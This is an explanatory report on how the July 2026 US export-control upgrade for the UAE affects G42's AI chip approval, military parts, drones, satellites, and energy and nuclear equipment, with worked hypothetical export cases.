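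MGX's treatment was also controversial because of the firm's connection to President Trump's family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify, including on whether it endangers national security. The connection is not evidence of how the sentence about MGX came to be in the notice.

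### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 have approval for less than nine months. Under the BIS notice, if the two do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to go through the advisory opinion process to keep it.

In the regulation itself, however, a note to the list provides that both authorizations expire automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The note does not mention becoming American, so G42 could fully meet the condition and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing.

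The deadline in the regulation is April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after BIS released the rule, but some law firms have given other dates. Egan and colleagues put it at April 10, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on July 14. Morgan Lewis wrote "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be January 1, 2028.

A larger problem is that BIS did not define "U.S. companies". There are at least three possible tests:

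- **Incorporation.** G42 could set up a new parent company in Delaware, which would be little more than paperwork.
- **Headquarters.** BIS uses this test for the eight American companies on the list and for Chinese companies in its chip rules. G42 would have to move its head office, or perhaps that of its ultimate parent, to the United States.
- **Ownership.** Americans might have to hold a majority of the shares, so that Emirati investors would give up control of one of the country's leading technology companies.

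The choice of test also affects how much the United States gains from the condition. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what Washington had received in return for relaxing its chip controls. Unlike a Delaware registration, American control of G42 would be a substantial concession. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the upgrade and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

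G42 has been looking for new investors. In mid-July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported in *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026) that by September 3 the company was in early talks to raise billions of dollars but had not settled the amount or form of the funding.

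Selling some shares to American investors might not be enough. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own part of G42, alongside the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, and BIS still classed it as a UAE-based company in July. BIS evidently does not consider a company American because it has American minority investors. New ones would help only if they brought a change of control or headquarters, or if BIS accepted a smaller change.

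The two companies can also apply to stay on the list as they are. To be sure of an answer by April 6 under the rule's timetable, they would have to apply by March 2. If the approvals lapse, suppliers will again have to apply for licenses wherever the regulations require one for the UAE. The note does not require G42 or Core42 to return chips they have already received.

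## Which military items and drone technology did it open?

The Emirati armed forces have full approval on BIS's list, but they still need the State Department's permission to order a fighter jet or a missile. Under STA they can receive mainly parts and support equipment, along with many civilian drones. State-owned weapons makers must get BIS approval before they can receive goods under STA. They did benefit from the UAE's removal from D:4, because American companies no longer need a special license to sell them ordinary goods for long-range drones.

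### Military goods on the Commerce list

When BIS announced the upgrade, it promised the UAE government access to "Commerce-controlled military items" under STA. These are the 600 series, the control list entries whose last three digits begin with 6. The US government moved most of these goods off the Munitions List in the export control reforms of the 2010s. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, for example, proposed new entries for aircraft and related items that the president had decided no longer needed to be there.

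The series ranges from small parts to ships. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* has entries for naval vessels, military ferries and pontoons, ground vehicles, aircraft, engines, military electronics, decoys and smoke equipment.

The State and Commerce departments can control different parts of the same aircraft. The UAE Air Force flies American F-16s, and the State Department controls the complete jet. Commerce controls most parts specially designed for it, such as a landing gear door, unless the Munitions List names them. The State Department controls the parts on that list, including bomb racks.

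The July rule changed nothing for some military goods, because they already needed no license for the UAE. The entry that covers decoys and bridges also includes field generators, searchlights and construction equipment designed for military use. BIS requires a license for these three only for a few destinations, such as China and Russia.

Exporters could also use some exceptions for other 600 series goods. LVS allowed small orders, up to $1,500 for decoys, military bridges and naval equipment. RPL, the exception for servicing and replacement parts, allowed one-for-one replacement of some parts in equipment already in the country. STA is more useful to an air force because it lets the force order in quantity and stock spares.

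| Goods | Agency in charge | How they can reach the UAE armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter jets, attack helicopters, armed drones, missiles and warheads | State Department | State Department license or a Pentagon sale, as before |
| Most specially designed parts for F-16s | BIS | STA |
| Decoys, smoke equipment and military bridges | BIS | STA |
| Complete military aircraft, vehicles and ships that are not on the Munitions List | BIS | STA if BIS has cleared the model, otherwise usually a license |
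| 600 series items under missile controls | BIS | Usually a license |
| Military field generators and searchlights | BIS | Usually no license needed, as before |
| Civilian drones that cannot carry 500 kilograms as far as 300 kilometers | BIS | STA |
| Civilian drones that can | BIS | Usually a license |

Police equipment has its own entries outside the 600 series, and STA covers only some of it. An American supplier can use STA to send batons, helmets and shields to an approved Emirati police agency, but can't use it for handcuffs, stun guns or water cannon.

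### What stays with the State Department

Nearly every important part of a missile remains under the ITAR. The Munitions List, as eCFR reproduces it, includes missile engines, warheads, target seekers, guidance systems, nozzles and motor cases. It also includes rocket motors, except hobby motors with no more than five pounds of propellant. The list also covers military explosives such as RDX and HMX, fighters, bombers, attack helicopters and armed drones.

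The State Department also controls help with such weapons. An American company needs its permission to train Emirati engineers to design a missile, even if the company ships nothing to the UAE.

The UAE's place in A:5 does not change the procedures for major arms sales. The UAE can buy weapons through the Pentagon's Foreign Military Sales program or directly from a manufacturer that has a State Department license. The US government must notify Congress of large sales by either route.

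When a buyer orders a weapon together with Commerce-controlled parts, the State Department can license the whole order. STA is therefore most useful for later, separate orders, such as spare parts for aircraft the Air Force already flies.

In an article on BIS's January 2026 drone rule, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported that the State Department had also recently eased its controls on some military drones. That decision was separate from the UAE's upgrade and came months before it.

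### Extra conditions for military goods

An exporter using STA for a thermal camera mainly has to consider who will receive and use it. For 600 series goods, the exporter also has to consider the purpose. According to the eCFR, these goods must normally end up with the armed forces, police, customs, prison, fire or rescue service of an A:5 country, or with the US government. A company can receive them to build, maintain or repair equipment for one of those agencies. Other uses qualify only if the US government has already authorized them separately.

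These conditions narrow the "full use" of STA that BIS granted to Emirati agencies and the eight American companies. For example, the Ministry of Education can't use STA to obtain decoys for itself, and Microsoft can't use it to buy military equipment for the guards at its data center.

BIS requires recipients to "complete the chain", which means that a 600 series item must ultimately reach an eligible agency, however many companies handle it along the way. The requirement still applies to an American part after a company builds it into a vehicle, even if the finished vehicle contains too little American content for the EAR to cover it.

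Individuals who receive 600 series items or technology under STA must also be nationals of an A:5 country or the United States. This can be an obstacle in the UAE, where most workers are foreigners. An American supplier could use STA to share repair instructions with an Emirati technician in the Air Force, but not with a Pakistani colleague.

Every party to the sale must also have appeared on an earlier US approval. The UAE Air Force should meet this test easily after decades of buying American equipment. A newly created agency might not, and its first purchase would then need a license.

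No Emirati company has approval for STA yet, so most military goods shipped to the UAE under the exception will probably go to government agencies. Government agencies, unlike private recipients, do not have to agree to American end-use checks.

Some items remain off limits even for the Ministry of Defense. Exporters can't use STA for any 600 series item under missile controls. The general restrictions in the eCFR also bar certain sensitive software and technology for military aircraft and engines from almost every exception.

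The $25 million contract limit can also affect inexpensive parts. If the Air Force buys $30 million of major defense equipment and $100,000 of 600 series spare parts under one contract, the spare parts lose the exception too. BIS uses the same limit to decide when it must notify Congress before licensing major defense equipment. The UAE's limit was $14 million before July, so Congress will no longer receive that notice for Emirati contracts between $14 million and $25 million.

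### Complete aircraft, vehicles and ships

BIS controls some military trainers, cargo planes and helicopters that are not on the Munitions List, as well as some unarmored support vehicles and naval vessels. An exporter can use STA for these only after BIS has cleared the particular model.

Anyone can ask for a clearance, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) noted. Officials from the Commerce, Defense and State Departments then consider whether the model gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. They also check whether buyers can get it from countries that are neither close allies nor partners in the export control regimes. If the advantage is not critical, or the model is available from such countries, they approve the request unless there is a broader foreign policy reason to refuse.

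All three departments must agree on which complete aircraft can be exported under STA, so the Defense Department has a veto that it lacks over additions to the approved list.

BIS clears models rather than individual customers. It adds each cleared model to a public table, and exporters can then use STA for it. If BIS cleared a military trainer years ago with NATO buyers in mind, an exporter should now be able to send it to the UAE Air Force under the same clearance, if the sale meets the other conditions. Officials would not first have to decide whether the UAE should have that aircraft.

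### Ten doors for an F-16

Suppose the UAE Air Force orders ten landing gear doors for its F-16s from an American manufacturer. BIS controls the doors for national security and regional stability reasons, so the Country Chart requires a license. The manufacturer checks that no missile control applies, because such a control would rule out STA.

The Air Force is on the approved list as part of the Armed Forces and is also an eligible military user. The manufacturer finds an earlier license that names the Air Force and another that names the freight company that will receive the doors in transit. It can then ship the doors under STA, after giving the Air Force the doors' ECCN, and file the export as usual.

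If the order instead comes from a subsidiary of EDGE, the state-owned weapons group, that has a contract to repair the Air Force's jets, the manufacturer needs a license because the subsidiary is not on the approved list. This is true even though the doors will end up on the same aircraft. A private repair company in Poland could receive the same doors under STA to work on Polish F-16s, because maintenance for an A:5 air force is a permitted purpose.

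The Air Force could avoid the problem by ordering the doors itself and having its own mechanics fit them. Giving them to the EDGE subsidiary to install would raise the unsettled question of whether a repair company counts as an end user.

### Ordinary goods for drone factories

EDGE's drone factories benefit more from the UAE leaving D:4 than from it joining A:5. While the UAE was in D:4, an American company could need a license to sell one of these factories an ordinary electric motor or desktop computer. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will help to design, build, operate or repair certain rockets or drones in a D:4 country.

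The requirement covered systems with a range of at least 300 kilometers and any rocket or drone whose range the exporter could not find out. No license exception was available, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to refuse an application if it judged that the export would contribute materially to the spread of such systems. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* calls these controls "catch-all" because they cover goods that BIS does not otherwise treat as missile technology.

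Since July 10, neither requirement has applied to projects in the UAE. This change does not depend on the approved list, so it helps state-owned and private companies as much as the Ministry of Defense. An American supplier can now sell the motor or the computer to an EDGE drone factory without a license if no other control applies.

A supplier still needs a license if it knows that the rocket or drone, whatever its range, will deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. BIS can also tell a supplier that it needs a license to sell to a particular Emirati company because the goods might reach a prohibited program. If the factory is building the drone for a customer in a country that remains in D:4, the supplier must also consider the restrictions on that country.

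The change does less for rocket makers. Their most important American components are on the Munitions List, so they gained easier access mainly to general supplies, such as machine tools for which no other rule requires a UAE license. Egan and colleagues wrote that "certain rockets and drones" could now go to the UAE without a license in some circumstances, but for rockets those circumstances are likely to be rare.

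### Americans who work on Emirati drones

BIS also restricts what Americans can do for foreign missile programs, even if no American goods are involved. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, an American needs a license to support missile projects in a D:4 country. The regulations treat some drones as missiles. Support includes taking a job, transporting foreign-made parts, arranging finance or negotiating a contract.

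Before July, the restriction could have affected an American engineer who joined an Emirati company to work on a long-range cargo drone built entirely from European parts, or an American bank that financed the project. It ended for the UAE when the country left D:4. BIS highlighted this change in its press release, saying that leaving D:3 and D:4 would "eliminate restrictions on support for the UAE's unmanned aerial vehicle programs".

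The State Department still controls American help with weapons, including military drones, and BIS's restriction did not cover work that required another agency's license. The engineer can therefore move to the cargo drone project without BIS's permission, but needs the State Department's approval to help the same company design an armed drone.

The UAE's move into A:5 also exempted Americans who work for Emirati companies from BIS's restrictions on supporting advanced chip production in China. As of August 2026, the exemption covered individuals working for companies headquartered in A:5 or A:6 countries, unless an owner headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country held a majority. It applied even to staff of Emirati companies that were not on the approved list. BIS did not mention this effect in its July Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates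 Under the Export Administration Regulations*.

### Buying an American drone

An Emirati agency that wants a finished drone benefits from two rule changes together. In January 2026, BIS let exporters use License Exception STA for some civilian drones subject to missile controls, but only for shipments to A:5 countries. The UAE joined A:5 six months later.

In its January Federal Register notice, BIS had in mind long-range cargo drones and agricultural drones with large spray tanks. Both qualify if they are below Category I. They are not in the 600 series, so the buyer does not have to be a military or police agency. For example, the UAE's environment ministry could order a drone with a 30-liter spray tank under STA, but a supplier would need a license to sell one to a private date farm.

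The January rule also removed the license requirement for some smaller drones, which can fly for 30 minutes to an hour in strong winds. That change applied only to countries in A:1, so it did not help the UAE. It soon mattered less, because BIS's August rewrite of the drone entry generally removed national security controls on drones with such short flight times.

Exporters cannot use STA for drone parts under missile controls. Besides the exceptions for temporary shipments, manuals and similar cases, they can now use RPL to replace a broken part. While the UAE was in D:4, RPL covered only a short list of missile-controlled items, mainly navigation equipment for vehicles such as manned aircraft and ships. Egan and colleagues and Morrison Foerster do not list RPL among the affected exceptions, but the general restrictions allow its use for missile-controlled items sent to countries outside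 D:4 and D:5.

RPL does not depend on the approved list either. The navigation unit in the Texas company's drone is controlled as missile technology. If the private survey firm in Abu Dhabi gets the drone under a license and the unit fails, the company may be able to send a replacement without a new license, as long as it meets RPL's conditions and the original license does not forbid it.

### EDGE, Anduril and other arms makers

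In November 2025, EDGE and the American defense company Anduril announced a joint venture to produce Omen, a drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an airplane. Emirati weapons projects like this one still need many approvals.

The July rule probably does not cover the main technology transfer. If Omen is on the Munitions List as a military drone, Anduril needs the State Department's permission to share the drone's design data and to help build it in the UAE. BIS's upgrade does not ease that requirement.

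Parts from the 600 series still need BIS's approval. Neither EDGE nor Anduril is on the approved list, so the venture can't receive these parts under STA. It could apply to join the list, and production for the Emirati armed forces would then be a permitted purpose. American suppliers can already sell the venture ordinary motors, tools and computers without the old drone license, though they still have to check for other controls.

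Even on the list, the venture would also face limits on its own exports. Suppose it used STA to obtain an American part and built it into a drone. It could supply the drone to the Emirati army without further authorization for the part, but it would need another authorization covering the part to sell the drone to the army of a country outside A:5.

Other arms makers face a similar problem. BIS can require a license for a foreign-made weapon that contains more than a set share of American 600 series parts, and no exception is available unless the US government is the user. A European company selling such a weapon to the UAE may therefore need BIS's permission, even if the buyer is the Ministry of Defense and could receive each of the American parts separately under STA.

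### How much American suppliers gain

BIS expects STA to better equip the Emirati military to help the United States in the region. The armed forces can get eligible parts without waiting for a decision on each license, which matters most when an aircraft can't fly until a part arrives. Crowell & Moring (2026) expected American aerospace and defense companies to benefit, and advised exporters to check whether shipments they already make under licenses could use a license exception instead.

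Drone makers had been asking for faster approvals for some time. According to DroneXL (2026), allied countries had been buying from Turkish, Israeli and Chinese suppliers because US paperwork took too long. Barker (2026) pointed out in *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* that relatively few of the world's leading drone manufacturers are American.

STA removes one disadvantage for these companies, but only when they sell to an approved user. The number of cases may also be small. BIS estimated that the January rule would save about 30 license applications a year across all the countries it covered, and that the July rule would save about 50 across all the exceptions it opened to the UAE. Neither estimate counts sales that companies never attempted.

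Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much military equipment goes to the UAE under STA. Exporters do not apply to BIS for these shipments, and the government keeps individual export filings confidential. Unlike large Foreign Military Sales, STA shipments of items such as F-16 parts do not appear in a public notice to Congress.

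## What does it change for satellites and spacecraft?

American companies can now send the UAE Space Agency an ordinary communications satellite, a planetary probe or most spacecraft parts under STA. They generally still need a license to send the same goods to the country's satellite companies. Rockets and the most capable imaging satellites remain under the ITAR, whoever the buyer is.

### Where the Munitions List ends

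Until 2014, the State Department controlled almost all American satellites as defense articles, including those that carried only telephone calls and television. The president then determined that many no longer needed that treatment, and BIS (2014) created four entries for them on the Commerce Control List, known together as 9x515: 9A515 for spacecraft and parts, 9B515 for test and production equipment, 9D515 for software and 9E515 for technology. According to a presentation by Kevin Wolf, who headed export administration at the Commerce Department at the time, the 15 refers to Category XV of the Munitions List, from which the goods were moved, and the 5 distinguishes them from the 600 series and other dual-use items.

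Which department controls an imaging satellite depends largely on how sharp its images can be. The October 2024 hardware and technology entries in BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) cover optical satellites whose telescopes have an opening of up to 50 centimeters. Those with larger telescopes are generally on the Munitions List. For radar satellites that operate between 1 and 10 gigahertz, the limit is a bandwidth of 300 megahertz, because a wider bandwidth produces a sharper image.

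The State Department also controls launch vehicles and the work of fitting any satellite to one. An American engineer therefore needs the department's authorization to help an Emirati team mount a satellite on a rocket, even if the satellite arrived under STA. The engineer also needs authorization to train the team or help it investigate a failed launch.

A satellite with a built-in defense instrument can stay under Commerce control. But the ITAR would apply if the satellite's Emirati owner wanted to remove the instrument or asked the manufacturer for technical data about it.

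Neither department controls the experience of being a space passenger, so an American company needs no export license to teach Emirati passengers how to put on a spacesuit, operate a hatch or follow emergency procedures.

### What STA covers

Most 9x515 goods need a license for the UAE on national security and regional stability grounds, and STA can remove both requirements. But exporters can't use STA for the more sensitive spacecraft until the Commerce, Defense and State Departments have cleared the particular model. The same is true of complete military aircraft.

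| Goods | STA for an approved UAE recipient |
|---|---|
| Communications satellites, planetary rovers and probes, and space habitats, unless they have one of the sensitive capabilities below | Yes |
| Optical satellites with a telescope opening of 35 centimeters or less that see only visible and near-infrared light | Yes |
| Optical satellites with an opening of more than 35 and up to 50 centimeters | Only if cleared |
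| Satellites that see further into the infrared, and some radar satellites | Only if cleared |
| Spacecraft that supply, assemble or service other spacecraft, and suborbital craft | Only if cleared |
| Optics and instruments for the sensitive imaging and servicing spacecraft | Only if cleared |
| Ground control systems, spacesuits and most specially designed parts | Yes |
| Radiation-hardened chips and thrusters under missile controls | No |
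| Certain simple parts, such as space-grade connectors and flight cables | Usually no license needed |

Even after clearance, an imaging or servicing spacecraft is ineligible for STA if it has a detachable propulsion system that the Munitions List designates as missile technology.

BIS requires a license to send these imaging and servicing spacecraft anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, so the UAE is not at a particular disadvantage. A supplier needs the same clearance to use STA for France as for the UAE.

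Exporters cannot use STA for 9x515 goods that are subject to missile controls. These controls cover certain chips that could protect a missile from the effects of a nuclear explosion, and thrusters with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by firing time) of at least 841,000 newton-seconds. The most powerful thrusters in the entry produce 667 newtons and would reach that limit if they could fire for a total of about 21 minutes. A 20-newton thruster would have to fire for almost 12 hours.

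The UAE's removal from D:4 changed less for spacecraft than for drones. Even for countries in that group, the eCFR lets exporters use several license exceptions to send 9A515 items controlled for missile technology reasons, either as part of a spacecraft or as replacement parts.

STA also covers technology for building and repairing ordinary satellites. It does not cover technology for the sensitive imaging and servicing spacecraft, or for radiation-hardened chips, unless the three departments have cleared it. Under STA, an approved Emirati agency could therefore buy a radiation-hardened chip that is not under missile controls, but it could not buy the know-how to make one without that clearance.

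The gap between A:5 and A:6 is large for space hardware. Exporters can now use STA to send a communications satellite to the Emirati government but not to Singapore's, because STA doesn't cover any 9A515 item going to an A:6 country.

BIS may soon change some of these controls. The White House budget office announced on June 15, 2026, that it had received a new interim rule on space exports from BIS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The new rule follows an October 2024 rule that reduced license requirements for less sensitive items. BIS does not appear to have published it yet.

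### Lighter conditions than for military goods

STA has fewer conditions for a satellite part than for a landing gear door. The final user does not have to be a military, police or rescue agency, and individuals who receive the part do not have to be nationals of an A:5 country. The parties to the sale also do not need to have appeared on an earlier US approval, which helps new space agencies and their suppliers.

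BIS also does not apply the "complete the chain" requirement to space items, according to the eCFR. But recipients must still be approved, and private recipients must agree to American end-use checks.

If the UAE Space Agency received an American satellite under STA, it would still need a license to launch it from China, because China is under a US arms embargo. Wolf said the policy was to deny such applications.

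### A motor for a solar panel

In a hypothetical case, three Emirati organizations each order a $40,000 motor from its American manufacturer for a communications satellite. The motor turns the satellite's solar panels toward the sun. BIS controls it as a specially designed spacecraft part, and no missile control applies.

The UAE Space Agency is a federal government agency, so it already has approval. The manufacturer can ship the motor under STA, following the same steps as for the Ministry of Defense's thermal camera.

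The sale becomes harder if the agency has hired a company to build the satellite. A builder that receives and installs the motor could count as the ultimate consignee or an end user, and would then need its own approval. This could reduce the benefit considerably, because space agencies often pay other organizations to build their spacecraft.

The second order comes from Space42, a satellite and AI company listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. The satellite operator Yahsat and the mapping company Bayanat merged to form it in 2024, and its largest shareholders are G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. BIS approved neither state-owned corporations nor private companies as a class, so Space42 would need its own place on the list whether or not these shareholdings make it state-owned.

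G42's approval does not help, because it covers only chips. Space42 provides satellite communications to the Emirati government, but BIS also excluded government contractors. The manufacturer therefore needs a license unless another exception applies. For example, the motor might qualify for RPL if it were a one-for-one replacement for a broken one.

The same problem can arise when Space42 buys a satellite from a European manufacturer. If the satellite contains enough controlled American parts to fall under the EAR, the manufacturer needs US authorization to deliver it to the UAE, and it can't use STA if the buyer is not on the list.

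The third buyer, a private start-up, also needs the manufacturer to get a license for the motor. But the LVS exception covers orders of up to $1,500 for many 9A515 parts, and some cables and connectors need no license at all. A start-up building a shoebox-sized satellite might get a fair number of its American parts this way, but it could have done so before July.

If Space42 or the start-up won approval for STA, it would be able to receive the motor after signing the consignee statement.

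### Does Dubai's space center count as a government agency?

The Mohammed bin Rashid Space Centre builds satellites and runs the UAE's astronaut program. It belongs to the government of Dubai, and BIS did not make clear whether its approval of the UAE government covers such a body.

In its Federal Register notice, BIS approved "government agencies of the UAE" without saying whether that includes the agencies of individual emirates. It is also unclear whether the center is an agency or a state-owned corporation. Its legal form under Dubai law would be relevant, but BIS did not say what test it would use.

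The center should arguably be included because it does public work for a government, and because BIS excluded corporations, contractors and grantees but not emirate-level agencies. However, the center also builds spacecraft for others. BIS might regard it as a contractor or grantee when it works on a federal mission with money from the UAE Space Agency, even if it qualifies as an agency when it builds a satellite for Dubai.

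The exporter bears the risk of guessing wrong, so a careful supplier would ask BIS in writing or keep applying for licenses. The center could also ask BIS to add it to the list by name, which would settle the matter for all its suppliers.

### No Emirati space company on the list

In July, the law firm Greenberg Traurig found that BIS had not publicly approved any commercial space company from the UAE. The firm concluded that the rule offered many companies a path to future benefits rather than immediate relief. An unofficial copy of the approved list still included no Emirati space company on August 26, and no approval appears to have been announced since.

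One company on the list, Amazon, is building a satellite internet network called Leo. BIS approved Amazon and its subsidiaries for full use of STA, so Amazon could receive eligible ground control equipment for its satellites at an Emirati site without an individual license, while Space42 could not.

SpaceX owns X.AI, which is also on the list, but X.AI's approval does not extend to SpaceX's satellite business.

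Emirati space companies also need licenses under the UAE's space law. The UAE Space Agency gave companies 90 days to obtain them, according to Gulf News' *UAE Space Agency gives companies 90 days to obtain licences* (2026). These licenses are separate from BIS approval and do not put a company on the American list.

### How much new access is there?

The UAE could already buy American space technology under license. The upgrade lets its government get some of it without waiting for a decision on each sale, but the more advanced imaging satellites are mostly outside that arrangement. In its press release, BIS promised only "certain commercial satellites and spacecraft" to the government and approved companies, while Ata's Gulf News article described the upgrade more broadly as giving the UAE access to advanced space technologies.

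The Emirati telecommunications regulator gave Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a 10-year license to run a satellite network and sell broadband in the country, according to TradeArabia's *UAE grants Starlink licence to offer satellite internet services* (2026). The license is not evidence that the July rule opened the market, because SpaceX can sell internet access from its own satellites without transferring one to an Emirati customer.

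The rule also changes little for launches. The Dubai center's imaging satellite MBZ-SAT went into orbit on a SpaceX rocket in January 2025, and Americans would still need the State Department's authorization to help fit a similar satellite to its rocket.

The UAE's deep-space missions are more likely to benefit, because BIS includes planetary probes among the spacecraft that can qualify for STA. The Dubai center worked with the University of Colorado Boulder to develop the Hope probe, which reached Mars in February 2021. The UAE Space Agency chose the same university as a partner for an asteroid belt mission that it announced in 2021 and planned to launch in 2028.

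American suppliers could use STA to send the agency many ordinary parts for the asteroid probe, but the scientific instruments may be harder to send. Hope carries an infrared spectrometer, which measures heat radiation from Mars, and BIS restricts the use of STA for instruments that detect radiation beyond the near infrared. If the asteroid probe needs a similar American instrument, the supplier will probably have to get a license or ask the three departments to clear it.

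## What does it change for energy, nuclear power, chip packaging and cyber tools?

BIS wanted STA to support the UAE's energy industries, but two of their most important companies can't yet use it. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company (ENEC), which developed the country's only nuclear power plant, are state-owned companies, which the approval for government agencies does not cover. Neither was among the companies that Crowell & Moring found on the approved list in August 2026.

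For cyber tools, a change that BIS barely mentioned seems to let American companies supply some surveillance technology to Emirati police forces and state-owned telecom companies without a license.

BIS did not say which controlled items it had in mind for each industry. The table gives some examples from the Commerce Control List.

| Item | Why BIS controls it | Government agencies and others approved for STA | ADNOC, ENEC and other unlisted buyers |
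|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion-resistant valves and pumps (2B350) | Chemical weapons | STA | LVS for orders up to $2,000, otherwise usually a license |
| Nickel-alloy valves with bellows seals (2A226) | Nuclear weapons | STA | Usually a license |
| Certain pressure sensors (2B230) | Nuclear weapons | STA | Usually a license |
| Advanced metal 3D printers (2B910) | National security and regional stability | Usually a license | Usually a license |
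| Turbines and generators for nuclear plants (2A290) | Nuclear weapons | Apparently no license needed, as before | Apparently no license needed, as before |

### Valves for gas fields

Much oil field equipment needs no license for the UAE. Large stainless steel pipes and valves have their own entry on the control list, but BIS requires a license only for a few destinations, such as Pakistan.

Equipment that resists strong corrosion is more likely to need a license. Some of Abu Dhabi's natural gas contains a lot of hydrogen sulfide, which attacks ordinary steel, so producers use valves and pumps made of more corrosion-resistant materials. A chemical weapons maker needs similar equipment because many of the ingredients are also corrosive. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, a guide to recognizing controlled valves, lists hydrogen sulfide among the substances these valves handle,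 along with phosgene, an industrial chemical that armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

Under the 2B350 entry in the eCFR, BIS controls valves wider than one centimeter if every surface that touches the chemical is made of a listed material. The materials include titanium, tantalum, glass and alloys with more than 25 percent nickel and 20 percent chromium. The entry also covers seal-less pumps that can move more than 600 liters an hour, and certain tanks, heat exchangers and distillation columns. It includes repair kits for glass-lined vessels because, as BIS explained in a rule republished by vLex, the kits could extend the life of vessels suitable for producing chemical weapons.

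BIS requires a license to export this equipment to any country outside the Australia Group. That still includes the UAE, but exporters can now use STA to supply approved recipients there. The Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure could receive a titanium pump this way, but could not order one on ADNOC's behalf, because ADNOC would be the end user.

Unlisted buyers did gain something when the UAE left D:3. The 2B350 entry lets exporters use LVS, the exception for small orders, for any Country Group B destination that is not also in D:3. The UAE is still in Group B, as BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* shows, so ADNOC should now be able to buy up to $2,000 of this equipment per order without a license. BIS's yearly cap limits the total to $24,000 for each customer and control list entry. BIS did not name LVS among the exceptions that the July rule widened.

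That is enough for a few small valves or spare seals, but an oil company fitting out a gas plant would quickly exceed it. A supplier can also use TMP to display a controlled pump at ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's annual oil and gas exhibition, which TMP did not allow while the UAE was in D:3.

The LVS benefit does not cover every industrial valve. BIS controls some bellows-sealed valves under a separate entry, 2A226, if they are made of or lined with aluminum or a nickel-rich alloy. These materials withstand uranium hexafluoride, the gas used to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy guide shows two packaged valves that a customs officer might easily confuse, one made of stainless steel and the other of Monel, a nickel-copper alloy. Only the Monel valve is controlled, and ADNOC would need a license for it at any price.

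Even approved recipients can't get the most advanced metal printers under STA, because BIS excludes these printers from the exception for all countries. They monitor the metal as it melts and correct the process as they go. Oil companies might want them because some oil producers have begun to print metal spare parts.

Hawkins reported that the rule would open oil and gas production technology to the Emirati government and approved companies. That is accurate, but the government does not produce the oil itself, and BIS made no promise to ADNOC like the one it made to MGX.

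### Fresh water from the sea

Desalination plants use some of the same corrosion-resistant equipment because salt water also attacks metal, but exporters could already ship much of it without a license.

BIS does not control equipment under 2B350 if it is both specially designed for a civil purpose, such as water purification, and unsuitable by design for use with the ingredients of chemical weapons. A filter housing built only for seawater could qualify for this exclusion, but a general-purpose titanium pump that works equally well with acid would not.

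Size and material limits exclude other equipment. Seawater pumps are often made of duplex stainless steel, which contains too little nickel to meet the 2B350 threshold. The entry covers titanium heat exchangers only if their surface area is between 0.15 and 20 square meters, and those in a large desalination plant are much bigger.

Many newer desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. BIS controls some similar filters because they can concentrate bacteria and viruses, but it expressly excludes reverse osmosis equipment.

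The remaining items are mostly general-purpose valves, pumps and smaller heat exchangers. Their buyers in the UAE are usually state-linked utilities or private project companies, and none of them is on the approved list. The main benefit of the July rule for desalination is therefore the small-order exception.

### Three agencies for nuclear exports

US exports to nuclear power plants fall under three sets of rules, and the July rule changed only one of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of reactors, their main components and fuel. The Energy Department controls nuclear technology and technical assistance, such as help with designing a reactor. BIS controls dual-use goods that have nuclear applications.

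STA can't replace a permit from either of the other agencies. The eCFR excludes any item under their exclusive control, even if the buyer is a government ministry.

BIS and the NRC control different equipment for the same nuclear plant. BIS controls steam turbines and generators intended for nuclear plants, simulators for training reactor operators, and casks of more than a ton for highly radioactive waste. The NRC controls the detectors that measure neutrons in the reactor. Either agency may control a pump, depending on what the manufacturer designed it for.

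The upgrade changes little for the most obviously nuclear items that BIS controls. BIS places turbines, simulators and waste casks under NP Column 2, the milder of its two nuclear controls, which is aimed at countries in Group D:2. The UAE was not in D:2 before July, so ENEC could apparently already buy these items without a license.

The stricter control, NP Column 1, covers goods such as the bellows-sealed valves. BIS's *Nuclear nonproliferation* traces these controls to a 1978 law that requires BIS to identify items that could matter for nuclear explosives. Suppliers need a license to send Column 1 goods anywhere outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which the UAE does not belong. STA now lets them send these goods to approved recipients in the UAE without that license.

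The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, which inspects the Barakah nuclear power plant, can receive Column 1 equipment under STA because it is a government agency. But ENEC, which developed the plant, can't receive the same equipment under STA for use there.

Approval would not cover every use, either. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* sets out a separate prohibition that applies regardless of an item's place on the control list. An American supplier that knew its valves were meant for a uranium enrichment plant would need a license even to sell them to a ministry.

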